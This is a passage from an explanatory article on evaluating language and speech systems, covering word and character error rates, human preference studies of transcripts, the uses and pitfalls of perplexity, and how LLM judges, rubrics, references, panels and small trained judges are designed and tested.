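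Mohapatra and colleagues used word and character error rates, for lack of a better metric, to test how well their system transcribed speech. When the same system answered spoken questions, they had four LLM judges decide whether each answer was equivalent to the reference.

### Which transcript do readers prefer?

Even for transcripts, error rates count every edit the same, whether it makes a sentence unreadable or only drops a silent letter. For *HATS*, a French dataset first published in 2023, Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by showing people a correct transcript and two faulty ones and asking which faulty one was better. The 1,000 comparisons used transcripts of French radio and television from ten speech recognition systems. Each comparison was judged by at least seven of the 143 volunteers, who could not declare a tie.

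The volunteers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a kappa for more than two graders) of 0.46. They were unanimous on 371 comparisons, which are the best test of a metric because the right choice is clear. In a follow-up study, *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked language models to reason briefly and pick the better transcript. SemDist, also in the table, is an embedding metric that compares whole sentences.

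| Scorer | Agreement on unanimous pairs | Ties on unanimous pairs | Agreement on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 23% | 49% |
| CER | 77% | 17% | 60% |
| SemDist, best version | 90% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 94% | not reported | 79% |

WER's 63% understates its advantage over a coin toss, because the researchers counted ties, where both transcripts had the same WER, as failures of the metric. The transcript that readers rejected had the lower WER in only about 14% of the unanimous pairs, and the other 23% were ties. Breaking each tie with a coin toss would raise WER's expected agreement to about 75%, and CER's to about 86%.

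Ties are common because WER is coarse, as *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026) points out. In a five-word sentence, WER can only change in steps of 20 points. One HATS item has the reference "encore du rock" ("more rock") and the transcripts "corps du rock" ("body of rock") and "encore du rok". Each transcript has one wrong word in three, so their WERs are equal. Their CERs differ because "corps" is four edits from "encore", while "rok" is one edit from "rock". The researchers also deliberately picked difficult pairs, including some with equal WER, so ties are probably less common in everyday use.

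GPT-4.1's drop from 94% to 79% on all pairs reflects the labels as much as the judge. The figures imply that it sided with the majority on about 70% of the pairs where at least one reader disagreed, compared with about 63% for the best version of SemDist. Because readers had to choose, some must have been guessing on those pairs, and no scorer can predict guesses.

Some language-model judges and embedding metrics agreed with the unanimous readers less often than CER did. As a judge, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters agreed with them 72% of the time, and the smallest Qwen3 model 50%. SemDist's agreement fell to 65% when it used a different French language model to compute its embeddings. An evaluator who replaces WER with an untested judge or embedding metric could do worse than one who switches to CER.

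CER may have had an advantage in French, where many letters are silent and a transcript can sound right but be misspelled. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, repeated the experiment in English. Their dataset, HATS-en, has 1,000 comparisons drawn at random from four systems' transcripts of audiobooks. The annotators agreed less than in the French study, with a kappa of 0.31, and were unanimous on 48.1% of the comparisons. They would have been unanimous on 25% by choosing at random, so unanimity is a weaker filter here than in the French study, where seven people choosing at random would almost never all agree.

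On the unanimous English pairs, WER agreed with the annotators 75.5% of the time and CER 86.3%. The best version of BERTScore did not beat CER, and the best version of SemDist beat it by a margin that was not statistically significant. WER and CER also ranked the systems differently. One system had a WER of 3.10% and a CER of 1.26%, while another had a WER of 3.28% and a CER of 0.97%. Sharma and colleagues recommend reporting CER by default, with a validated embedding metric as a second check. They did not test LLM judges, so it is unclear how much a judge would add in English.

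A metric that takes little compute can therefore close much of the gap if it counts units of the right size. On the unanimous French pairs, switching from words to characters closed 14 of the 31 points between WER and GPT-4.1, and more than half of the gap if ties are broken at random. Character error rate needs no model, and anyone can check the result by hand.

### Errors that change the meaning

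Smaller units help with misspellings and half-heard words, but not with a small error that reverses a sentence's meaning. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, give the example of a speaker who said in a talk, "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One system left out "not", and another kept it but added "Uh, well" at the start. The transcript without "not" has the lower WER, 8.3% against 16.7%. Its CER would also be lower, since "not" and its space are four characters and the two fillers with their spaces are eight.

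SMART is meant to count only the errors that matter. It divides the transcript into short segments and finds the ones that differ from the reference. A language model then answers set questions about each difference, with the surrounding sentences as context, and fixed rules use its answers to label the difference consequential or inconsequential. Gu and colleagues compared the labels with the majority vote of five people on a sample of segments. SMART had an F1 of 0.843 for finding consequential errors, while the same model scored 0.745 when asked directly for a verdict. BERTScore reached only 0.331, even with a cut-off chosen to suit the test data, because it flagged harmless differences along with serious ones.

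By these labels, most errors were harmless in five of the seven systems that Gu and colleagues compared, but about two thirds were consequential in the other two, both versions of Whisper. One commercial system, Qwen3-ASR-Filetrans, had an overall error rate of 9.64% and a consequential error rate of 3.60%. Its competitor Doubao had a higher overall rate, 11.13%, but a slightly lower consequential rate, 3.42%. Qwen is therefore clearly ahead on overall errors but not on consequential ones, where the difference is too small to show that Doubao is better.

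In *Interactive ASR*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead ask a language model whether the whole transcribed sentence means the same as the reference. On 120 pairs, the model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.83 with the average human rating, about the same as an individual expert's. The researchers then had a simulated user correct transcripts of English podcasts and videos. Between the first and second rounds of correction, WER fell only from 11.08% to 10.82%, while the share of sentences with the wrong meaning fell from 6.03% to 3.66%. The fall in wrong meanings may be somewhat overstated, because the same model made the corrections and judged them.

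For the bridge question, only the year matters. A rule that extracts the four-digit number from each answer and compares it with 1937 would pass candidates A and C and fail candidate B, with no more computation than WER. But it would also pass "The bridge never opened in 1937", and it would not work for a question about why the bridge took four years to build.

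## Perplexity: how predictable a text is

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, whereas ROUGE and error rates compare a candidate answer with a reference. Frederick Jelinek and colleagues introduced it in 1977 to measure the difficulty of speech recognition tasks, and it later became the standard score for language models. Evaluators also use it on answers, but its meaning depends on which model supplies the probabilities and which text that model processes.

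### From probabilities to a score

A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, 3.16. Multiplying the probabilities to get 0.01 and taking the fourth root of 1/0.01 gives the same result more quickly. The text is about as unpredictable as one in which each token is a choice among three equally likely options.

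The lowest possible perplexity is 1, when every token has a probability of 1. Perplexity has no upper limit, and in a short text one very unlikely token raises it a lot. If the last probability in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the perplexity would rise from 3.16 to 10.

### Which model, and which text?

Papers report three different scores under the name of perplexity:

| Score | Model that supplies the probabilities | Text |
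|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity | the model under test | ordinary text that it did not train on |
| Reference perplexity | the model under test | the reference answer |
| Generative perplexity | a second model | the candidate answer |

Held-out perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text, not whether it answered a particular question correctly. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for example, evaluates models on 18,523 documents that include books, Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and computer code. Some of the perplexity comes from the text itself, since nobody could predict every word. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) points out that this part is the same for every model on a given test set. If the models also share a tokenizer, the one with the lower score has predicted the text better.

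To compute reference perplexity, the evaluator gives the model the question and records the probability the model assigns to each token of the reference answer. The model doesn't write an answer, so the score is weak evidence of what it would have written. As *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) notes, a model can assign a higher probability to correct solutions than to incorrect ones and still fail to produce a correct one. Conversely, a model that would correctly answer "1937" may assign a low probability to "The bridge opened in 1937" because it usually answers in one word.

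Generative perplexity scores the candidate and needs no reference. Suppose we give a second model the question about the Golden Gate Bridge and then the three answers. The probabilities below are invented, with each word counted as one token and punctuation ignored.

| | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| A (right, short) | 0.05 | 20 |
| B (wrong) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.02 | 3.6 |
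| C (right, long) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.05, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.05 | 3.9 |

Candidate B gets the best score even though the model gave "1957" a probability of only 2%, because the four ordinary words before it offset the year's low probability. Candidate A has no other words to offset its unusual opening. If the model had given "1957" a probability of 0.1%, B would have scored 6.6, behind C. Some researchers use perplexity to flag false answers because a false fact can raise it, but short or unusual wording can raise it just as much.

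Another limit is that held-out and reference perplexity require access to the probabilities the tested model gives to a text someone else wrote. Many commercial services return only the generated text, and those that also return probabilities may do so only for tokens their own model generated. Evaluators can still calculate the generative perplexity of these services' answers by scoring them with any openly available model.

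### Different tokenizers, different scores

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the model's tokenizer splits the text into, and tokenizers differ between models. Suppose one model treats "1937" as a single token with a probability of 0.04, while another splits it into "19" and "37" and gives each a probability of 0.2. Both give the whole year the same probability, since 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04, but the perplexity is 25 for the first model and 5 for the second.

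Bits per byte corrects this by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. The evaluator sums the negative base-2 logarithms of the probabilities and divides by the number of bytes. In English, most characters are one byte. The year totals 4.64 bits under both models and is four bytes long, so both score 1.16. The correction can be large. In *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026), a new tokenizer lowered perplexity on test text by 12%, but bits per character, a closely related measure, fell by only 0.9%.

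Comparisons across languages remain unfair, because scripts differ in how many bytes they need. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) gives the example of Khmer, whose characters typically take three bytes each, while Latin letters take one. If two models assign equal probability to equivalent sentences, the language with more bytes gets the lower score. The paper recommends comparing the total negative log-probability on translations of the same text, without dividing it by anything.

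Even within one language, bits per byte depends on the tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) calculated it for untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral metric would score them equally. On English web text, however, the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. With a larger vocabulary, the text needs fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits because there are more to choose from, and the two effects don't cancel out.

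Schaeffer and Koyejo also tested whether models with fewer bits per byte do better on tasks. They used 85 models that other researchers had trained with the same architecture and documents but different tokenizers. For each benchmark, they correlated the models' task scores with their bits per byte on the benchmark's own text, including the reference answers. If bits per byte ranked the models well, the correlation would be near −1. The correlations were −0.30 for school mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and 0.02 for a grammar test. Noise partly explains these weak correlations, since the task scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. But the grammar test had the weakest correlation even though it had the least noise.

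They explain this by dividing the bits of a correct multiple-choice answer into three parts: those for answering with one of the listed options at all, those for choosing the right option, and those for wording it in a particular way. Accuracy depends only on the choice, but in 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the bits for answering with a listed option. The bridge reference has a similar problem, because only the year matters but the other four words also add bits.

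### A wrong copy with a near-perfect score

Averaging can also hide a decisive error in a long text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple task in which a model has to copy a string of 0s and 1s. Perplexity here is a form of reference perplexity, since it measures how much probability the model assigns to the correct copy.

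The proof assumes that the model is a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and that its position embeddings, which encode where each token stands, are "compact". Veličković and colleagues say that most common types meet this condition. The proof also assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token and never gives any token a probability of zero. Finally, it assumes that there is an infinitely long string that the model copies correctly however much of it the prompt contains, giving each correct bit a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin.

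The argument rests on a continuity theorem by Pasten and colleagues (2025). If two prompts have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough share of their positions, the model's output probabilities are almost the same for both. Suppose a model correctly copies a string of *N* bits. Flipping one bit changes only 1/*N* of the positions, so the theorem applies if *N* is large enough. The model's probabilities hardly change, and it outputs the original string again, which is now wrong in one place.

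The mistake barely raises the perplexity of the correct copy. Every bit except the flipped one is about as probable as before. The flipped bit is improbable, but its penalty is limited because no probability is zero, and averaging divides that penalty by *N*. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.999 to every bit it outputs, which leaves 0.001 for the flipped bit. The original string has a perplexity of 1.001 at any length. The altered string has a perplexity of 1.008 at 1,000 bits and 1.002 at 10,000, although the model copies it wrongly both times. If the model were completely certain of the original, the altered string's perplexity would approach 1, the best possible value, as the length grew.

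Veličković and colleagues checked this with a small Transformer trained on copying and with Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. They compared a string of zeros with the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

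The theorem shows that such strings exist, but not that they are common in ordinary text. It doesn't give a practical estimate of how long a string must be for a particular model, and it assumes that the model can copy an infinite string without error, which is a lot to assume of a real model. If the model samples its tokens at random instead of always choosing the most probable one, it will only probably fail on the altered string, and only under further conditions on confidence and length. The proof does not cover generative perplexity, where a second model scores the candidate. In the copying task, an exact-match check would catch the error.

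### When the more accurate model loses

Perplexity can mislead even without averaging over a long text. Veličković and colleagues also consider yes-or-no questions, with a model that always gives its chosen answer the same probability, called its confidence *c*, and is right in a share *a* of cases:

ln(perplexity) = −*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*)

Many combinations of accuracy and confidence give the same perplexity. Plotting them produces an equal-perplexity curve, which shows how much more accurate a model has to become to make up for greater confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time with 60% confidence has a perplexity of 1.88, while one that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence has a perplexity of 2.53. A developer who picks the model with lower perplexity would therefore choose the less accurate one. The more confident model would need an accuracy of more than 86%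 to have the lower perplexity.

Perplexity can also rank a hesitant model below a less accurate one. A model with 90% accuracy and 60% confidence has a perplexity of 1.74, while a model with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence gets a better score of 1.65.

Whether this is a fault depends on how people will use the model. If they rely on its probabilities, for example to decide when to ask an expert, they have good reason to penalize overconfidence. People who see only the answers would usually prefer the more accurate model.

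The researchers tested how often perplexity picks the wrong model in practice by training a Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of 1s. They saved a version every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, perplexity ranked the versions well, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and the task score. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so versions with worse perplexity tended to score better, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. Perplexity is therefore least reliable for choosing a model when the test questions differ from the training data.

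### Word lists that beat trained models

Generative perplexity has become the standard score for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it one token at a time. Computing their exact held-out perplexity is generally impractical, so researchers have them generate texts and score these with an older model, usually GPT-2 Large. A system that always outputs the one text to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability would get the best possible score. To detect such repetition, many researchers also report unigram entropy, which measures how varied the tokens within each text are.

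Franca and Tong built four samplers that need no training and produce nonsense, and compared them with trained models on two collections, LM1B (128-token texts) and OpenWebText (1,024-token texts). Lower scores are better.

| Source of the text | LM1B | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 56.9 | 17.1 |
| Best trained diffusion model | 72.1 | 19.3 |
| Periodic: a list of the most common tokens, repeated in a loop | 29.4 | 19.6 |
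| Mirror: random tokens, then the same tokens again | 62.0 | 40.8 |
| Phrase bank: common five-token phrases in random order | 79.4 | 60.7 |
| Top-*k*: common tokens in random order | 75.0 | 99.9 |

On LM1B, the looped list and the mirrored text beat every trained model, and the looped list also beat real text by a wide margin. On OpenWebText, only one trained model scored better than the looped list, while the random common tokens beat only two trained models. The loop probably does well because GPT-2 can easily predict the list after processing it once. Unigram entropy did not flag the loop either. The OpenWebText loop scored 5.93, above the 5.48 of real text, because the list contains 400 different tokens, even though the system writes the same list every time.

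The trained models' scores were misleading too. CoBit-M had the best generative perplexity of any trained model on OpenWebText, but it came last among them on average across six measures of how closely generated texts resemble real ones. Franca and Tong tried four LLM judges, three of which ranked all four samplers below every trained model. However, a judge that reads each text separately can't detect that a system keeps producing the same one, so the researchers also recommend measuring diversity.

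These systems wrote free text rather than answers to questions, but perplexity shows the same weakness on explanations. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, wrote a deliberately empty explanation of a model's prediction, with phrases such as "the outcome is what it is". Its perplexity was 17.37, not much worse than the 15.10 of a real explanation of a credit decision. A repetitive list of the factors behind that decision scored far better than either, at 4.65.

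Perplexity can also suggest a loss of quality that readers might not notice. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) hide an identifying code in generated text by steering the model away from some of its most probable tokens. This raised the median perplexity from 4.22 to 9.58. When an LLM judge was asked which text seemed more human, it chose the coded text in 49.0% of pairs and the ordinary text in 39.7%. The perplexity and judge tests used texts from different models, so they don't show that the same texts got worse on one measure and better on the other. Still, the size of a rise in perplexity clearly doesn't measure how much quality has fallen.

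### Tracking training and finding damage

Perplexity is most useful for comparing closely related models on a fixed text. During training, it often shows progress before accuracy does. For example, a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems may stay near zero for a long time while the probability it gives to the correct solutions is already rising.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether this helps developers choose training data. They compared small models trained on 25 different collections of text, and checked whether the collection that produced the better of two small models also produced the better of two larger ones. On a set of mathematics problems, this held for 51% of pairs when they used exact-match scores, about as good as guessing, and for 90% when they used bits per byte on the correct solutions. When they averaged scores across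 all 30 benchmarks, the improvement was much smaller, from 77.0% to 83.7%. Schaeffer and Koyejo's weak correlations don't contradict this, because their models used different tokenizers, which affect bits per byte directly.

Developers can also check whether a change has damaged a model by measuring perplexity on the same text before and after. *zip2zip* (2025) describes a method that lets a model combine tokens into longer ones as it works. On a multilingual collection, the perplexity per byte of a Phi-3.5 model with 4 billion parameters rose from 1.88 to 2.00, which the paper treats as a modest loss in language modeling. Measuring per byte matters because the method changes the number of tokens in the text. A rise like this shows that something has got worse, but not which answers are affected.

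A sudden rise in perplexity, as measured by a second model, can reveal garbled output. Unusually low values are also worth checking, since the looping "her sister" transcript would probably have had a very low perplexity. Counting repeated phrases would catch that failure.

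## How a language model judges an answer

An LLM judge responds to written instructions with a verdict on an answer, whereas perplexity requires only a model's probabilities. An evaluator can therefore ask the judge directly whether the answer is correct, without relying on shared words or predictable phrasing.

### From prompt to score

The evaluator first writes a prompt that contains the question, the candidate answer, a criterion, the permitted verdicts and often a reference answer. For candidate B, it could read:

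> Use the reference answer to decide whether the candidate answer is correct. Accept different wording and extra details. Mark the candidate incorrect if it contradicts the reference or does not answer the question.
>
> Question: When did the Golden Gate Bridge open?
>
> Reference answer: The bridge opened in 1937.
>
> Candidate answer: The bridge opened in 1957.
>
> Give your reason in one sentence. Then write only True (correct) or False (incorrect) on the last line.

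The judge should reply that the two years differ, then write "False". Candidates A and C should both get "True". A gives the same year as the reference and leaves out only words already in the question. C gives the same year in different words, and the instructions allow its extra details. "The bridge never opened in 1937" should get "False" because it contradicts the reference, even though it scored well on ROUGE and word error rate.

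The instructions matter because "correct" can mean several things. An evaluator who wanted answers without added details would tell the judge to reject C. The reference also doesn't include how long construction took, so the judge can't use it to check C's "four years". If C had contained "ten years" instead, a judge that used only the reference would still accept it.

A short program called a parser then extracts the verdict from the reply. If the prompt asked for "correct" or "incorrect", a parser that searched for "correct" would accept every answer, because "incorrect" contains that word. For ratings from 1 to 10, Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, take the last whole number in the reply. If the reply doesn't end with a number in that range, they ask again, up to three times in all. On the bridge question, this check would catch a reply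 that ended with "1937" instead of a rating.

Finally, the evaluator averages the verdicts. If "True" counts as 1 and "False" as 0, the three candidates average 0.67, which is the share of correct answers. The evaluator can also collect several verdicts on each answer and average those first.

Other designs change what the judge returns or who does the judging, and evaluators often combine them:

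| Design | Result | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Label against a reference | right or wrong | questions with a known answer |
| Score on a scale | a number, such as 1 to 10 | qualities that vary by degree, such as clarity |
| Choice between two answers | the better answer or a tie | open-ended tasks and closely matched systems |
| Checklist or rubric | a verdict on each requirement, or a score with a defined meaning | long answers with several requirements |
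| Probability-weighted score | an average over the possible scores | small differences that whole numbers hide |
| Panel | the combined verdicts of several models | cases where judges tend to make different mistakes |
| Small trained judge | a label or score | large numbers of similar answers |

### MT-Bench and G-Eval

Two papers from 2023 established much of this practice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, in categories such as writing, reasoning and mathematics. The paper described judges that score one answer from 1 to 10, judges that choose between two answers, and versions of both that also receive a reference answer.

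A direct comparison can reveal small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Comparing 10 systems takes 45 pairings, and 20 systems take 190. Each pairing also needs two judgments if the evaluator wants to guard against a judge's preference for the first or second position. Separate scores need only one judgment per answer, but Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

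"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" compared GPT-4's choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. When GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time. Counting ties lowered the figures to 66% and 63%, so the higher figures leave out many of the closest comparisons. People voted for the answer they preferred, so their votes don't show how well GPT-4 detected factual errors.

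G-Eval (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) scores a text on one criterion at a time, such as coherence or relevance. The evaluator describes the task and the criterion, and a language model writes the evaluation steps. The evaluator then adds these steps and the text to the prompt, and the model fills in a score, typically from 1 to 5.

Liu and colleagues noticed that judges usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, and that on some tasks most texts got the same number. G-Eval therefore weights each possible score by the probability that the model gives it:

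score = *p*(1) × 1 + *p*(2) × 2 + *p*(3) × 3 + *p*(4) × 4 + *p*(5) × 5

Suppose the model gives one summary a 3 with probability 0.6, a 4 with 0.3 and a 5 with 0.1. It gives another a 3 with probability 0.6, a 2 with 0.3 and a 4 with 0.1. The most probable score is 3 for both, but the averages weighted by probability are 3.5 and 2.8. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so the researchers estimated the weighted average by asking for 20 scores per text and averaging them.

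On SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by people, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings, compared with 0.165 for ROUGE-L. Without the probability weights the correlation was 0.502, and without the model-written steps it was 0.500. Most of the improvement over ROUGE therefore came from simply asking GPT-4 for a rating. The weights helped more with the weaker GPT-3.5, raising the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

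In 2023, Chiang and Lee found in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* that ChatGPT's ratings were closer to human ratings when the prompt asked it to explain them. Many newer models reason before replying even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Researchers now also test judges on benchmarks such as *JudgeBench* (2024), and evaluators often write instructions for each task instead of using one general prompt.

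### Rubrics, criteria and repeated scores

A rubric defines what each score means. If the question is why the bridge took four years to build, a 5 could require every cause in the reference and no false ones, while a 3 could require half of the causes. The prompt template in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes all five points of its scale this way. With a checklist, the evaluator checks for each cause separately and counts how many the answer covers. SMART's fixed questions about transcription errors work similarly.

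In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of a judge's prompt contributed on writing tasks. They took 200 writing instructions and nine model-written texts for each, and had 36 people with writing expertise rate the texts. They then paired texts written for the same instruction and checked whether the judge and the human raters scored the same text higher. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge and the raters agreed.

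| Prompt | Fill in a passage | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Without the rubric | 76 | 78 | 74 | 72 |
| Without the list of traits | 78 | 82 | 78 | 76 |
| Without the reference | 72 | 64 | 64 | 56 |

Removing the rubric raised disagreements from about one pair in ten to one in four. Each task had only 50 instructions, so the small differences between the rubric and the traits may be due to chance, but the drops from the full prompt are much larger.

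Shorter additions help too. Lail and Markham tested several on RewardBench 2, using 1,753 questions with four answers each, of which one is the best. The judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, and succeeds only if the best answer gets the highest score outright. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| Technique | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 71.7% | |
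| Add an already scored example to the prompt | 72.4–73.8% | 0.7–2.1 |
| Add a one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 3.0 |
| Average eight scores | 81.5% | 9.8 |
| Average eight scores, with criterion and example | 82.6% | 10.9 |
| Average eight scores, with criterion | 83.6% | 11.9 |

The 13.5-point gain that the paper highlights also involves a change of model. It compares the average of eight scores from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given the criterion, with a single score from the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku reached 85.8% with the criterion and 84.8% without it, so most of its success came from averaging.

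Averaging reduces random variation in the scores and breaks ties. Ties counted as failures, and they fell from 20.4% of questions with one score per answer to 4.5% with eight. Some of the gain therefore comes from finer scores, which G-Eval's weights are also meant to produce. Averaging just three scores gave about 70% of the gain.

For each category of question, the criterion was a sentence listing what the judge should focus on. For mathematics, it listed valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. Adding it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics from 61.2% to 73.2% with one score per answer, but lowered Sonnet's from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight scores averaged. A drop that large on 183 questions is unlikely to be chance, so an evaluator should test a criterion on the judge that will use it. Lail and Markham also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and note that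 reasoning might replace some of the benefit of averaging.

### What a reference adds

A judge can grade the bridge answers by comparing their years with the year in a reference answer. If it has no reference, it must produce the correct year itself. Current models can probably do that, but obscure facts and long calculations are harder to get right.

A judge can also misgrade answers to a question that it can solve itself. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade answers to a problem about buying five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The total is $280, which GPT-4 got right when it solved the problem alone. As a judge, it was given answers of $115 and $295, and marked $295 correct. Its explanation listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 but added them up to $295.

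The researchers then tested three prompts on ten mathematics questions, showing the answers in both orders, which gave 20 cases per prompt. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 cases. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and was then given its own solution as a reference. The reference gave GPT-4 no outside information, but solving the problem separately kept the candidates' mistakes out of the solution. The sample is small and the model is old, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges.

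The judge's knowledge limits the accuracy of any reference it writes. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) points out that a judge whose own answer is wrong will penalize correct ones. If the judge wrote "1957" for the bridge question, it would accept candidate B and reject A and C.

References also help with open-ended writing. In the *RAVEL* test, removing the reference did more harm than removing the rubric, even though there are many good ways to write an essay. For texts written from scratch, the judge's preferences matched human preferences in only 56% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most of the references were professional texts, so they probably gave the judge an example of the expected standard.

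Some judges ignore a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference provided. Each judge saw one candidate that matched the new reference and one that matched the original. On SciQ, a set of science questions, replacing references with unrelated answers of the same type had these effects:

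| Judge | Accuracy with original references | Accuracy with replaced references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% on this test. Lee and colleagues found that judges often rejected answers that matched the replaced reference. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Replacing references with plausible wrong answers, which are closer to the errors in real datasets, caused a smaller drop of 22.0 points.

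A judge that ignores the reference may give the better verdict when the reference is wrong, as with the "37 to 41 weeks" answer about pregnancy. But the judge needs to follow the reference when the question is about a fictional world, a company's own rules or a fact that changed after the judge's training. Replacing a few references in a trial run would show whether a particular judge tends to follow the reference or ignore it.

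### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of different models in place of a single judge. A panel can correct one judge's mistake if the others don't make it too. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, which made nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Shared errors remained even when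 the judges came from different model families or used different prompt styles.

Choosing the panel separately for each answer can help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a small predictor for each of ten judges. Each predictor uses features such as the text's length and topic to estimate how likely its judge's score is to be close to a human expert's. The system then picks the judges with the highest estimates and gives the more reliable ones more weight. For checking whether answers were faithful to retrieved documents, its scores had a Kendall's τ of 0.68 with human ratings, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten. Adding weak judges to a good one can therefore make the result worse. The predictors need human ratings to learn from, and only some of what they learn carries over to new subjects.

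### Small models trained to judge

An evaluator can also train a model specifically for judging. *FairJudge* (2026) lists earlier examples, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus. Some trained judges are very small. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 210 million parameters that reads the question, candidate and reference together and returns the probability that the candidate is correct. The model gives no reasons that an evaluator could check when a verdict looks wrong.

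It was trained on about a million answers that a much larger judge, Nemotron, had labeled right or wrong. Eleven people labeled a sample of answers and agreed with Nemotron 97.5% of the time. The researchers then used Nemotron's labels to compare several ways of grading. The fixed rule extracts the final answer, then applies ROUGE-L to questions about a passage (CoQA and SQuAD-v2) and exact matching to multiple-choice questions (MMLU).

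| Grader | CoQA | SQuAD-v2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 67.0% | 72.3% | 88.1% |
| Small trained judge | 88.2% | 89.3% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 90.0% | 81.1% | 98.3% |
| JudgeLM 33B | 31.8% | 53.5% | 66.6% |

The small judge did about as well as Gemma, which is more than 50 times larger. The comparison could favor the small judge, because its training labels came from the same source as the labels used to score it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared Nemotron's labels with human ones and found no substantial bias from using them.

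JudgeLM did badly although it is far larger and was trained to judge. It scores answers from 1 to 10, which is a different task from checking them against a reference, and the researchers counted any score above 5 as "correct". Training on the right task helped even a general model. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with Nemotron on 50.2% of MMLU answers with prompting alone, and on 94.3% after training on the same data as the small judge.

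## Which scores agree with human graders

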